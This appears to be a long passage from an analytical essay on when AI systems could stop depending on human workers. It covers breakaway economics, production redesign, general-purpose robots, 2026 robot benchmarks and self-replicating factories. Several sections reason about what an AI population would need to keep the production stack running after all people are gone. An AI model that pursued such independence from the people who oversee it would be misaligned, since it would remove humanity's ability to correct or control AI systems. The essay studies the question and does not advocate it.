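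Edhan and Hellman also show that more automation can help bring about breakaway even when it lowers output. Suppose a firm in Economy A replaces workers with AI that does the job slightly worse. Total income falls from 100 to 98, but the income of artificial labor rises from 25 to 30, while machinery still earns 35% of the total, or 34.3. At the same saving rate, saving from these two sources rises from 24 to 25.7. This brings breakaway closer as long as the cost of the next round of automation rises by less than 1.7.

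The cost of automating more tasks may rise sharply toward the end. In the simplest version of the model, automating a further 0.1% of all tasks costs ten times as much when 99% are already automated as when 90% are. An economy could therefore break away and later need workers' savings again to automate the last few tasks. Edhan and Hellman avoid this by letting the required pace fall as automation nears completion. They define breakaway as lasting only if, whenever the economy is on the edge of losing it, the surplus does not shrink.

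After breakaway, automation no longer depends on workers' savings, but the model's savers still include the machines' owners, who are people and rely on courts to protect their property and banks to keep their accounts. If they all died, there would be no income to save, and we could not tell from the earlier surplus of money whether the machines could replace worn-out equipment.

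## Redesigning production so that the hard human step disappears

A firm that can't automate a step can sometimes change the product, the materials or the building so that nobody has to do it. Tesla had trouble with its mat-laying robot, so it left out the mats. In the laundry example, a combined washer-dryer removes the need to move wet clothes from one machine to the other. Machines then do four of eight tasks instead of four of nine, although no machine has become better at handling clothes.

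### Changing the surroundings instead of the machine

In 1960 Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, wrote a paper on whether machines would manage companies. He pointed out that engineers can make a machine work in a complicated place either by making it flexible enough to cope or by simplifying the place and keeping it stable. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, traces Simon's predictions to a principle Langlois calls cognitive comparative advantage. Under this principle, we can tell which tasks suit machines only if we understand how machines and people process information differently. People are good at coping with variety, so a firm that removes the variety also removes much of its reason for employing them.

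David Autor calls the second approach environmental control. Robots install windshields on assembly lines, where every car arrives in the same position. When a stone breaks a windshield on the road, a technician replaces it, because removing the old glass and preparing the frame differ a little each time. Cars also need a simplified environment, since they run well only on smooth pavement. Americans have covered an area about the size of Ohio with roads, parking lots and similar surfaces.

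Autor's clearest example is a warehouse system from Kiva, a company that Amazon bought in 2012. Workers used to walk and climb among the shelves to find each item. Kiva put the goods on uniform racks, which simple robots carried across a flat floor to a worker who stayed in one place. The robots did not need to recognize or grip products. People still took the items off the racks, though Amazon has since introduced robot arms for some of that work.

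In Cotra and Lee's interview, Lee applied the same idea to humanoid robots. He said robots with poor hands could still do most tasks, but someone might "have to redesign all the machines in the world to have bigger knobs". A robot with good hands would fit into existing workplaces without those changes.

But simplified surroundings need upkeep, such as mending the road and keeping the warehouse floor clear. If people do that work, the redesign has only moved the human step. This may go unnoticed for a long time, because a car would run for months on a road that nobody maintained.

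### Tomatoes, circuit boards, car bodies and factory motors

Farm workers used to pick California's canning tomatoes by hand, returning to each field several times because the fruit ripened unevenly. No machine could find the ripe ones and remove them without damage. In the 1940s Jack Hanna, a plant breeder at the University of California, Davis, began breeding a tomato for a machine that did not yet exist. The fruit on his plants ripened nearly all at once and was firm enough to survive rough handling. Coby Lorenzen, an engineer at the same university, led the design of a harvester that cut the whole plant and shook the tomatoes off.

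The tomato harvester went on sale around 1961, but in 1964 growers used it on only about 4% of California's canning-tomato acreage. At the end of that year the US government closed the Bracero program, which had let farms hire temporary workers from Mexico. By 1968 machines harvested about 95% of the acreage. A dozen or more people rode on each harvester to throw out green fruit and clods of earth, until electronic sorters took over much of that work in the 1970s. The redesign worked where customers did not mind the change in the product. American farms still pick most fresh tomatoes by hand, because these are softer and have to look good.

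Circuit boards changed more slowly because several industries had to change together. Components used to have wire legs, which went through holes in the board before soldering. Machines inserted the common shapes, and people inserted many of the others. Surface-mounted components have flat contacts instead. One machine prints solder paste onto the board, another sets the components on it, and an oven melts the solder. IBM used an early version in the 1960s, but surface mounting accounted for only about a tenth of components in the mid-1980s and became the usual method in the 1990s. Workers still load the reels of components, repair faulty boards and insert awkward parts such as large connectors. Many components are now too small for people to place by hand at any useful speed, so workers could do little of the machines' work if the machines failed.

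Redesign can also remove steps that machines already do. In 2020 Tesla began casting the rear underbody of its Model Y in large pieces of aluminum, which replaced about 70 smaller parts. Robots had done most of the welding, so the change eliminated more robots than people. Casting required enormous presses and an alloy that needs no heat treatment, since heating would warp such a large part. Technicians have to maintain the dies that shape the metal, and changing the part can require a costly new die. Production now depends on fewer machines, but relies more heavily on each of them.

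Factories took decades to redesign around electricity. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David asked why electric power, on sale in cities from 1882, did so little for American productivity until the 1920s. In steam-powered factories, one engine turned overhead shafts that drove each machine by belt, so machines had to stand where the shafts could reach them, often on several floors. Many owners who bought a motor put it in place of the engine and kept the shafts. Factories gained much more from putting a motor on each machine, because they could then build on one floor, arrange machines in the order of the work and move heavy pieces with overhead cranes. Workers spent less time hauling and tending belts, and the factories needed electricians instead.

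Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery in 1899 and did not supply half until about 1920. David attributed roughly half of the speed-up in manufacturing productivity growth in the 1920s to the spread of motors inside factories. Factory owners had little reason to abandon buildings that still worked, whereas tomato growers buy new seed every year, which probably helps explain why growers switched in four years and factories took four decades. The AI production stack is more like the factories, because firms design chip plants and power stations to last for decades, although a rush to build new ones would shorten the wait.

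### Handing AI a run of neighboring steps

Computer work is easier to rearrange than physical production because the building doesn't have to change. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, by Mert Demirer, John Horton, Nicole Immorlica and two co-authors, models production as a fixed sequence of essential steps. A worker either does a step by hand or has AI attempt it, checks the result, and repeats until it is right. If each check takes time t and AI succeeds with probability q on each attempt, the step takes the worker t/q on average.

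The worker can also let AI do several neighboring steps in a row and check only the last result, an arrangement that Demirer and colleagues call a chain. Every step must succeed, so the average time is

t of the last step / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

Their example has three steps. The first takes 25 units of time by hand and 25 to check, and AI succeeds at it 95% of the time. The second takes 6 units by hand and 3.5 to check, but it is hard for AI, which succeeds 30% of the time. The third takes 8 units by hand and 4 to check, and AI succeeds at it 90% of the time.

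| Who does what | Worker's time |
|---|---|
| Cheapest choice for each step alone: AI does only the third | 25 + 6 + 4.4 = 35.4 |
| AI does the second and third as a chain | 25 + 14.8 = 39.8 |
| AI does all three as a chain | 15.6 |

The firm gives the second step to AI, even though a person does it better, so that nobody has to check the output of the first step. Checking that output takes as long as doing the work, and the firm can skip the check only if AI does both steps. The chain fails about three times in four, but each failure takes only 4 units of the worker's time.

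The chain's advantage depends on failed attempts wasting little. In the example, a wrong answer wastes only the time spent checking it. If each failed attempt also ruined material worth about 7 units, the chain would lose its advantage, so a chip plant that cannot reuse spoiled wafers would benefit much less from it. The check also has to reveal mistakes made earlier in the chain.

The order of the steps matters too. In another example from Demirer and colleagues, two of four steps are easier for AI and two are hard. If easy and hard steps alternate, the best plan is to do all four by hand, which takes 28 units. If the two easier steps are next to each other, AI does both as a chain and the total falls to 24.2. Demirer and colleagues take the order as given, but a firm that could reorder its steps this way would give half of them to AI without any improvement in the AI.

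Improvements in AI may suddenly change how a firm divides work between AI and people. In a two-step version of the example, a firm uses no AI until a measure of AI quality reaches 0.5. It then uses AI for the easy step, and at about 0.92 it has AI do both steps in a row. The worker then stops doing the hard step, but the worker's total time does not jump, because the extra checking takes as long as the manual work it replaces. Beyond that point, improvements in AI save time faster than before.

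### Whether workers already hand over neighboring steps

Demirer and colleagues looked for chains in data on how people use AI. They took about 18,000 tasks from a US government database of occupations and used records of conversations with Anthropic's Claude to see which tasks AI was already doing. The database does not give the tasks' order, so they asked a language model to arrange each occupation's tasks in a plausible sequence. They also used 525 business processes from an industry association, whose members had recorded the order of the steps.

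Tasks done by AI were next to each other more often than in randomly shuffled sequences. Runs of AI tasks averaged 1.45 tasks in the occupations and 1.16 in the business processes, so most runs were a single task. AI was about 11 percentage points more likely to do a task if it also did the one beside it. That gap shrank to 4 to 6 points in comparisons within similar occupations or similar kinds of activity, which is still sizable when AI does only 13% of the tasks. In those comparisons, whether AI did the task two places away made no clear difference.

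The evidence on whole workflows is mixed. AI did less of the work in business processes where the AI-suitable steps were more scattered, even if the share of suitable steps was the same. Among occupations, the estimated effect of scattering was small and could have been zero. Demirer and colleagues suggest that the effect is visible only where someone recorded the true order of the steps. That is plausible, but the AI-use labels for the business processes are weak evidence too, because they came from matching each step to the most similar occupational task, and only 4% of steps were counted as done by AI.

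All these results are associations, as the paper says. Neighboring tasks may go to AI because they are similar in ways the comparisons don't account for. The records also cover chatbot conversations, so they provide little evidence about the physical steps in a mine or a chip factory.

Every chain in the model ends with a human check, so the model can't show how the need for people would end. Chaining also doesn't make the AI more capable. In the three-step example, the chain raises the number of steps done by AI from one to three, but AI working alone would get all three right about 26% of the time with or without the chain, so output without humans stays the same.

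### When the list of essential tasks changes

A redesign like the tomato's is different because it can make some output possible without humans even if machines become no more skilled. Suppose a plant has 100 essential tasks, and people do five of them that no machine can do. Developing machines for those five might take decades and might fail. If a rebuilt plant doesn't need those five tasks, the remaining 95 are all automated, and it needs no people for daily production from the day it opens. A forecast based on progress in robot hands would have put that date much later.

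A rebuild can also add a task. If the new plant had the same 95 automated tasks and one new task that only people could do, such as resetting a die, its automation share would rise from 95% to 99%, but its output without people would still be zero. A new task does harm even if machines can do it slowly. With σ at 0.3, adding one task that runs at a tenth of the pace of 100 others would cut output by 39%. (These are illustrative figures.)

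In Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), McCluskey notes that Jones assumes a fixed set of tasks. Jones and Tonetti do this deliberately. They argue that when tasks are complements, adding more could easily reduce output, which is hard to reconcile with the benefits of invention. Their list therefore contains only old tasks, such as "till the soil", which people have done in different ways: by hand, with an ox and plow, and with a GPS-guided tractor.

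Under that approach, "harvest the tomatoes" is still on the list, and Hanna's new plant counts as an improvement in machines' productivity at harvesting. This is reasonable for measuring growth, because it doesn't matter to GDP whether the machine or the tomato changed, but it is less helpful for judging dependence. Someone who tested a machine on the old tomatoes would have concluded that harvesting had no fallback, which would have been true until farmers planted the new ones. The list of steps that still need people should therefore record both how well a machine does each step now and whether anyone has a design that avoids it.

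A redesign can also be more abrupt than the smooth switch from people to machines in Jones and Tonetti's model. If a new plant removes five expensive tasks at once, output could jump when it opens.

But all four of the redesigns above depended on breeders, engineers and builders, and the tomato took about twenty years from the first breeding work to widespread use. Capable AI could do much of the design, which turns a problem of robot dexterity into one of engineering, where AI has improved faster. It would still have to build prototypes, test them and install the new equipment. Firms also redesign for customers who want the fastest chips. An AI population trying to survive without people could accept older, slower chips, which take fewer steps and less precise machines to make but use more electricity per calculation. If it started that redesign only after the people had gone, it would have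 to finish before the existing equipment wore out.

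## Whether general-purpose robots would automate many remaining tasks at once

Each kind of plant needs its own redesign to remove the human steps that are hard to automate. A robot that could do most physical work might instead take over hundreds of steps within a few years, without a redesign. AI's dependence on people would then end much more abruptly than if machines learned the remaining tasks one by one.

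### One ability per task, or one for all

Suppose production needs 1,000 tasks, and engineers need a separate breakthrough for each. Each breakthrough arrives at a random time, T years away on average, and a task that has waited ten years is no closer to automation than one that has waited a day (an exponential distribution). While m tasks remain, the average wait for the next breakthrough is T/m. The average time until only j tasks remain is therefore

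T × (1/1000 + 1/999 + … + 1/(j + 1))

Machines can do 95% of the tasks after about 3T, 99% after 4.6T and the last one after 7.5T. The average wait between automating the last two tasks is T, because only one breakthrough is still missing. If T is five years, machines take 15 years to reach 95%, 23 to reach 99% and 37 to finish. For the last five years, on average, they can do 99.9% of the tasks, but output without humans is still zero.

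Suppose machines can do 95% of the tasks, and a single ability, such as handling unfamiliar objects as deftly as a person, would let them do many of the remaining 50 at once. The table illustrates this case, assuming that each missing ability takes five years on average.

| What the last 50 tasks need | Average time until machines can do all 50 | Tasks automated at the final step |
|---|---|---|
| A separate ability for each task | 22 years | 1 |
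| One ability for 40 tasks, a separate one for each of the other 10 | 15 years | Usually 1 |
| Four abilities, each for about a quarter of the tasks | 10 years | About 12 |
| One ability for 49 tasks, another for the last | 7.5 years | 1 or 49 |
| One ability for all 50 tasks | 5 years | 50 |

The long wait for full automation disappears only if nearly all the tasks depend on the same ability. Even if one breakthrough lets machines do 40 of the 50 tasks, automating all 50 still takes 15 years, because the other ten are automated one at a time. Anyone who expects reliance on human labor to end early and abruptly has to argue that general-purpose robots could do almost every essential task.

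### Cotra and Lee on what robots lack

Cotra expects AI to automate most of the hard physical tasks at about the same time. In her interview with Lee, she points out that programmers automated arithmetic, chess and some kinds of search with a separate program for each. Companies then automated coding, conversation, essay writing and history questions at about the same time, by training models on a very broad mix of examples. She thinks physical work will follow the same pattern. Factory machines each did one job, and self-driving cars handle far more variety but can still only drive. Mining, building power plants and repairing robots would require general-purpose machines, which she considers plausible because developers have begun to train robots by imitation and by trial and error.

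Lee objects that robots have nothing like the touch sensors and fine control of a human hand. Dancing is fairly easy for a robot because it is mostly physics, but picking something up without crushing it takes exactly the right force. He also suspects that the hand may depend on a kind of technology that engineers don't have. Airplanes outdo birds in some respects, but nobody can build a machine that flies as efficiently as a bird and lands on a branch. A robot's finger also does not heal after a cut.

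Wear is another obstacle. Lee said a prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge and need repair within days, while a human body can work for decades. Cotra asked whether one should simply extrapolate the trend if production of good humanoids doubled every year. Lee agreed that costs fall predictably once mass production starts, but not that reliability improves predictably. He said Waymo's driving software already handled 99% of cases ten years earlier, and it was very hard to predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%.

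The number of robots in use depends as much on how long each one lasts as on how many are made. Cotra's rough figure for current output is 10,000 humanoids a year. If each one lasted only a week, about 190 would be working at any time, whereas if each lasted five years, the fleet would grow to 50,000. If output doubled every year from 10,000, manufacturers would have built 100 million in total after a little over 13 years. That falls within the ten to twenty years Lee allows for going from a good prototype to robots everywhere, so the two timelines differ mainly in their starting dates.

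Both agree that the humanoids on sale are not yet very useful. Many go to laboratories, shows and companies that collect training data. In one of the longer industrial trials, robots from the American company Figure spent about eleven months loading sheet-metal parts for welding at a BMW plant in South Carolina. According to Figure, the forearm was the part that failed most often. This is consistent with Lee's concern about hardware, but it doesn't establish how fast forearms will improve.

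Cotra asks why robot hands are poor, and in particular whether someone could build a great one for $100 million. If so, an AI population that badly needed a few good hands could get them at that price. If nobody knows how to build one at any price, there is no fallback for the tasks that need it.

### Brooks's argument about touch

Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of iRobot, which makes the Roomba, has built humanoid robots since 1992. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), he argued that it was "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to do manual jobs as well as people and more cheaply within decades. His current company sells wheeled warehouse robots, so he has a commercial interest in the question, but his argument doesn't depend on it.

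Brooks says learning from huge amounts of data worked for speech, images and text because engineers had already found good ways to capture and prepare each kind. Telephone engineers, for example, had worked out which parts of a sound a listener needs. Nobody has a comparable way to record, store and replay touch. Tesla and Figure said they would train their humanoids on videos of people working, which show how hands move but not what they feel. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors of one broad type, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. In a Swedish laboratory's video, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. After an anesthetic numbs her fingertips, she fumbles and takes about four times as long.

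Brooks treats the match-lighting experiment as evidence that robots need touch. It is also mildly encouraging for self-sufficient AI, because the woman did light the match. A machine that worked at a quarter of the human pace would be a reasonable fallback. If machines already did 95% of a sector's tasks and did the rest at that pace, the sector would keep about 71% of its output with σ at 0.3. But the woman still had feeling in the rest of her hand and a lifetime of practice, and no robot starts with either.

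One reader of Brooks's essay objected that a woman born without a sense of touch holds down a job. Brooks replied that she works in law, and that people on assembly lines constantly reach into places they can't see. Another reader suggested that robots could use signals people can't sense, such as infrared or ultrasound, much as self-driving cars use lidar. Brooks answered that he opposed only the plan to rely on ordinary cameras. That narrows his claim considerably, because his prediction of failure doesn't cover a company that adds touch sensors and collects data from them.

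A third reader noted that skeptics had also thought language models could never master language without experience of the things words refer to. Brooks had conceded in the essay that the models mastered it anyway. The reader added that the internet supplied the text, and that no similar store of data exists for dexterity. This lack of data is probably the weakest point in Cotra's analogy with language, and companies are now trying to supply it by recording hundreds of thousands of hours of people at work.

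Brooks also doubts the hardware. Most robot hands are still two parallel jaws, a design from the 1960s, and he says nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industry. He expects many specialized machines, some with wheels and some with suction cups, to replace today's humanoids within fifteen years, though people will still call them humanoids. If he is right, the remaining tasks would be automated in several steps, each by a different machine. He also warns people to stay three meters away from a full-size walking robot, because its legs can hit hard if it falls. That danger is a reason for slow adoption, but it would not matter to an AI population with no people left to injure.

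### How developers train robots to follow instructions

Most general-purpose robot software now uses a vision-language-action model, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes as taking in a camera's view and a written command, then controlling a robot arm. To train it, developers start from a model that already connects images with text. People operate robots by remote control while the system records the images, the instruction and the movements, and the model learns to predict the movements.

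Le Fil Robotique's *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026) describes how the Chinese company Meituan trained a robot model. The developers used 147 million examples of images with text, and 15,060 hours of movement data from 12 types of robot. The model learned to output movements as separate symbols, as a language model outputs words, and then to produce smooth, continuous motion. Finally, it practiced on real robots, with people taking over when it went wrong. The developers kept both the model's failed attempts and the people's corrections, so it learned what to avoid as well as what to do.

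Remote-control data is expensive, so Nvidia's GR00T 2, released in November 2026, also learns from video of people. The model predicts how the scene will change as well as how the robot should move, so it can learn from video even without a record of motor commands. According to *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* (易, 2026), Nvidia used about 403,000 hours of first-person human video, 10,000 hours of people demonstrating with hand-held grippers and 23,500 hours of remote-controlled robots.

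### What the robots of 2026 can do

易 reports a comparison in which adding more human video raised GR00T 2's average progress on 72 real-robot tasks from 50% to 70%. Progress includes partial credit for unfinished tasks, so it is not a success rate. Still, the gain spanned many tasks and came from the kind of data that Brooks thought insufficient.

The table shows how often robots succeeded in other tests. The tests differ too much to rank the models against one another.

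| Model | Test | Success |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T 2 | 50 tasks new to the robot, with no demonstrations | 40% |
| GR00T 2 | The same tasks, after five demonstrations of each | 95% |
| GR00T 2 | Lining and wetting a laboratory funnel, learned from human demonstrations | 65% |
| π0.7 | Folding T-shirts with an arm that had no folding data | 80% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Two-armed tasks in the RoboDojo test | 64.9% |
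| GPT-6 Astra | The RoboLab-120 test | 74.8% |

Physical Intelligence, an American company that makes general software for robots, reports in *π0.7* (2026) that a single model now performs a wide range of tasks as well as versions the company had tuned for each. It also reports that the model can follow instructions in kitchens it has never seen. In the T-shirt test, the model did about as well as experienced human operators using that arm for the first time, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. The company supplied all of these results itself.

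Success can also depend on the wording of an instruction. In an early air fryer test, π0.7 succeeded 5% of the time, then 95% after someone spent half an hour rewording the instructions, according to BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence, a hot robotics startup, says its new robot brain can figure out tasks it was never taught*. The robot evidently already had the skill. A language model might reword instructions as well as a person, in which case robots could do some tasks that seem to need a human if they were given better prompts.

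The last two models in the table are the general models behind chatbots, from Anthropic and OpenAI. Their scores suggest that general intelligence carries over to physical tasks, as Cotra expects. *MotorMind* (2026) explores the same idea with a general model that controls a robot through simple movement commands and needs no robot data. But these models are slow. GPT-6 Astra took 18.56 seconds for each decision, while a fast version of GR00T 2 takes about an eighth of a second. The slower pace is enough for a robot to fold a towel but not to catch a slipping part.

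Brooks cited a colleague's list of fifteen chores that any eight-year-old can do, such as hanging up a dress shirt with one sleeve inside out. In December 2025 Physical Intelligence published *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics*, which reported that its latest model could do a series of very difficult handling tasks after fine-tuning, or extra training for the particular job. This result therefore shows robots learning tasks quickly rather than all at once. GR00T 2's jump from 40% to 95% also required training for each task, although the five demonstrations took less than three minutes per task.

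Robot hands are improving too, but less evidence has been published. Nature Will (2026), a San Francisco company, announced a model for hands with many joints, which it said was trained on more than a million hours of first-person human data. The announcement gave no success rates. Docca (2026) writes in *Practice Makes Precise* that robotics research is shifting from walking to delicate work such as aligning gears and connecting cables, which robots now rehearse in simulation.

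A 95% success rate is still low for a factory. A robot that does one job a minute would fail three times an hour. If it noticed each failure and tried again, it would fail both tries in only one job in 400, assuming the tries were independent. But if half the failures came from something the model misreads every time, such as a reflective surface, at least one job in 40 would fail however often the robot retried. Companies seldom publish how many hours their robots run between failures. According to a customer account published by Physical Intelligence, newer models have raised success rates and throughput in commercial use, but a remote team still intervenes when the robots need help.

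### Five hours on a motor production line

Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, reported a more detailed test in a real factory. They work for Neuromeka, a South Korean robot maker, and ran the test on the company's own electric-motor line in Pohang. Machines already did most of the line's work, but people still pushed three flexible cables into holes in each motor's circuit board and soldered them. The gap between cable and hole is 0.3 to 0.6 millimeters, and the cables bend differently every time.

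The station had two robot arms, one with a gripper and the other with a soldering iron. A conventional program set the order of steps and repeated fixed movements wherever nothing varied. Kim and colleagues used learned controllers only for grasping the motor, inserting the cables and guiding the iron. When a force sensor detected a stuck cable, the arm pulled back a few millimeters and tried again. Another sensor slowed or stopped the robots when a person came near, so the station needed no fence. Each learned task required less than 20 minutes of recorded data.

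The robots made 108 motors in 5 hours and 10 minutes of net running time and failed on two of 324 cables, a success rate of 99.4%. If the two failures occurred on different motors, they affected about 2% of the motors. In both, a cable snapped into its hole and vibrated, and the software registered it as in place too early. A worker fixed each failure in about 47 seconds.

The net time leaves out three stoppages, one when solder jammed in its feeder and two when the operator forgot to load cables. Someone also had to load parts and remove finished motors every 12 to 15 minutes. Kim and colleagues later added software to catch eight kinds of fault, but in tests it detected only 78% of soldering failures, and they still consider regular human inspection necessary.

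The robots took an average of 159 seconds per motor without safety pauses, compared with 141 for an experienced worker. With pauses included, they averaged 172 seconds, calculated by dividing the net running time by 108 motors. South Korean rules give workers ten minutes off in every hour, which raises a worker's average to 169 seconds, so the robots and a person were about equally fast.

The gain came from freeing the operator to run another machine and test motors while the robots soldered. Kim and colleagues estimate that this would raise output at that stage by 81% to 99%. Output of finished motors would rise by only about 5%, because the stage is a small part of the roughly 53 minutes of work on each motor.

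Kim and colleagues' comparison with a general model is the most useful evidence on whether many tasks will be automated at once. They fine-tuned π0.5, an earlier Physical Intelligence model, on the same small amount of data. Their own controllers succeeded more than 99% of the time at each task, and the general model did worse, especially at precise positioning. On cable insertion it also did worse than a conventional program. This may be partly because the general model was older and the engineers knew their own system best. But the successful version took about a year to develop, including dividing the job into steps and choosing what each controller should look at. They also used their approach to brush sauce onto chicken, so much of the method transfers to new jobs, but engineers must redo some of the work each time.

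### How far success and failure would spread

The results suggest that tasks share only some abilities. Recognizing objects, following instructions and planning a sequence of movements are improving together, across many tasks and kinds of robot. Users can switch the Chinese model in *Qwen-VLA* (2026) to a new type of robot by changing the written description of the robot. Delicate force control and durable hands depend more on hardware and on data that few companies have.

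Tasks that are rare in the training data also lag. *MotorMind* notes that the coverage of that data limits how well dedicated robot models perform. *Colosseum V2* (2026) tested such models in simulation on 28 tasks, varying the scenes, instructions and movements, and found that they still had limited ability to generalize. Household video should help a robot carry boxes or clear a jam, but it probably contains nothing about realigning a lithography tool. So the row of the earlier table with four separate abilities seems a better guide than either extreme. In that case, the last step would automate about a dozen tasks at once, but it might take years to arrive.

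Robots that share a design can also share its weaknesses. Many developers take a trained language model, attach an untrained component that generates movements, and train the two together. *APT* (2026) reports that this distorts what the language model had learned, and is an important reason why robots fail to follow unfamiliar instructions. Robots from several companies could therefore fail at the same kinds of request. The shared flaw is also easier to fix, because a single change to the training method could help all of them.

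Once robots did all the repairs, a weakness in the model they share would be dangerous for an AI population without people. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that a faulty update or an unfamiliar condition stops every robot using the model, including the ones that would fix the others. Over 50 years, the chance of at least one such failure is about 39%. With three unrelated models, any of which could restart the other two, the chance that all three fail in the same year is one in a million. But models trained on the same videos and built to the same design could share weaknesses, so the real protection would be weaker.

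## Self-replicating factories and the share of their own parts they can make

Robots that could do every job in the AI production stack would still wear out, and replacing them would take motors, bearings and chips. Engineers who hoped to build industry on the Moon have asked since the 1970s how much of itself a production system can make, because whatever it can't make would have to come from Earth by rocket. They call this share "closure". A factory with 90% closure makes 90% of what it needs to copy itself.

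### Designs for factories that copy themselves

In 1979 a NASA working group considered how a 100-ton payload could make a million tons of solar cells on the Moon. According to Freitas and Merkle, machines that made only solar cells would need 6,000 years, while machines that first copied themselves would need less than 20. NASA then paid for a study in the summer of 1980.

*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes a self-replicating lunar factory. A 100-ton "seed" would land on the Moon and spend a year unpacking itself into a disk 120 meters across. Mining robots would dig up soil, a chemical plant would separate it into useful materials, and other machines would cast, cut and assemble the parts under a roof of solar cells. The seed would make 100 tons of its own components per working year, which the study's growth table counts as two calendar years,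 presumably because lunar nights last two weeks. After ten working years there would be 512 factories, or more than 12,000 if they cooperated on each copy.

The team chose the 100 tons and the one-year copying time partly as convenient round figures. Its estimates for the parts of the seed added up to between 63 and 146 tons, and Freitas and Gilbreath call them crude. NASA's next leadership did not fund the idea.

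*Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) proposes starting with much less. The first shipment weighs 7.7 tons and includes small excavators, chemical plants, eight 3D printers and three humanoid robots. It can't copy itself, but it can make cruder, heavier machines from lunar soil. Those machines make better ones, and so on until the sixth generation makes everything. In the paper's spreadsheet model, this takes 12 tons of landed equipment over about 20 years and ends with 156 tons of machinery. With faster manufacturing, 41 tons of landed equipment grows into as much as 40,000 tons.

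Metzger and colleagues assume full closure, so their model does not show that it is possible. They set the share of electronics made on the Moon at 90% in the third generation, then 95%, 99% and 100%. They expect that after another couple of decades of progress, robots will build lithography machines on the Moon as easily as people build them on Earth. They also leave out the cost of the workers on Earth who would operate the early robots remotely.

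The model does show how much depends on the speed of manufacturing. A 300-kilogram printer that makes 0.1 kilograms an hour and runs 70% of the time needs about six months to print its own mass, though the paper gives about three. At such speeds, each generation could need up to ten years to make the next.

RepRap, an open-source 3D printer that Adrian Bowyer began at the University of Bath in 2005, is a working example on a much smaller scale. Early models could print about half of their own parts, not counting nuts and bolts. Their owners bought the motors, electronics and metal rods, and assembled each copy by hand.

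| Design | Starting mass | Time per copy or generation | Closure | What comes from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA study | 100 tons | 1 working year | 100% as the goal, 90–95% as the cheaper choice | Chips, bearings, precision instruments |
| Metzger and colleagues | 7.7 tons at first, 12 to 41 in total | About 2 years | Rises to an assumed 100% | Whole machines at first, later only chips |
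| RepRap | Roughly 10 kilograms | A few days of printing | About half of the parts | Motors, electronics, rods, assembly |

Sources disagree on what share of its own parts the NASA design could make. *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016) gives only 80% for what appears to be the same factory, so a fifth of each copy would come from Earth.

### Matter, energy, information and parts

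Freitas and Gilbreath divide closure into three requirements. A system has matter closure if it can handle and shape everything it is made of, energy closure if it can generate enough power in the right form, and information closure if it can direct the whole process. A lunar factory that people steered from Earth would lack information closure even if it made all its own parts.

Matter closure has two levels. Parts closure means the factory can make every component of every machine in it. Materials closure means it can also extract every substance those components need. The distinction matters because any machine looks self-replicating if someone supplies it with complicated enough parts. John von Neumann, the mathematician who founded the theory of self-reproducing machines, saw this problem. The NASA team gave the extreme example of a robot that copies itself by inserting the last fuse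 into a nearly finished duplicate.

The team therefore planned to make its demonstrations harder in stages. A robot would first assemble a copy of itself from supplied parts, and the copy would have to do the same. Next, the robot would also make other products. Then it would have to start from only metal bars and sheets, and finally from only rock and soil. Laboratory robots have mostly worked at the first stage. Freitas and Merkle report, for example, that a group at Johns Hopkins University defined self-replication as assembling a copy from passive components.

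Parts closure is hard to reach because each machine that fills a gap has parts of its own. Suppose a factory needs 1,000 kinds of part and each kind requires, on average, r new kinds to make it. Those need r more each, and the total is

1,000 × (1 + r + r² + …) = 1,000 / (1 − r)

The list ends at 2,000 kinds if r is 0.5 and at 10,000 if r is 0.9, but it never ends if r is 1 or more. Freitas and Gilbreath state that r must be below 1, though the figures here are illustrations. Designers can lower r by using the same few screws, motors and shafts everywhere.

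For materials, they calculate how much soil a factory has to process per kilogram of output to get enough of one element:

Soil needed = share of the element in the output / (share in the soil × extraction efficiency)

The lunar soil in their table is 13.2% iron but only 0.00144% copper, and they assume an efficiency of 93%. Each kilogram of a machine that is 60% iron and 0.5% copper would therefore require about 5 kilograms of soil for its iron and about 373 for its copper. If the factory processed only 5 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machine, and every other material were as plentiful as iron, it would have 99.5% of its materials by mass but almost no copper.

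The study's results show the same pattern. With the mix of 84 elements that American industry uses, a factory must process almost 3,000 kilograms of soil per kilogram of output to reach full materials closure. With the 18 elements of the lunar design, it needs 45 kilograms. Either mix exceeds 90% closure with 14 kilograms or less. The designers made closure easier by, for example, choosing aluminum wire insulated with spun rock.

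Industry on Earth has already solved much of this problem. Freitas and Merkle quote the engineer George Friedman, who said that American factories as a whole can clearly make more factories. Some critics objected that this economy includes people, who also have to reproduce. Freitas and Merkle reply that a system that makes all of its own structure is self-replicating even if people control it. Their reply defines the term but doesn't show that the factories could keep running without people. An AI population on Earth would inherit mines, mills and machine tools that already supply one another, whereas a lunar factory would start with almost nothing. The AIs would mainly lack the work and knowledge of the people who run this equipment.

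### Why the missing part is usually a chip

The parts that designers plan to import are called vitamin parts, after vitamin C, which humans have to eat because their bodies can't make it. Studies of space manufacturing that Freitas and Gilbreath cite found that 90% to 96% closure was attainable for particular products. The missing parts were small, light and hard to make.

An old plan for a factory in space, in L5 News' *Off Planet Industry*, shows how small a share of a factory's inputs an essential import can be. The factory would turn 143,000 tons of lunar material and 4,900 tons of supplies from Earth into 100,000 tons of products. The supplies included 21 tons of dopants, about 0.014% of all inputs. Silicon needs these added elements to work in a solar cell or a chip.

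Chips are at the top of everyone's list of vitamin parts, as Friedman put it, because many tons of equipment produce a few ounces of them. The NASA team set aside 3 tons of its seed for making electronics. One of today's most advanced lithography machines weighs about 180 tons, more than the whole seed, and a chip plant needs hundreds of other machines.

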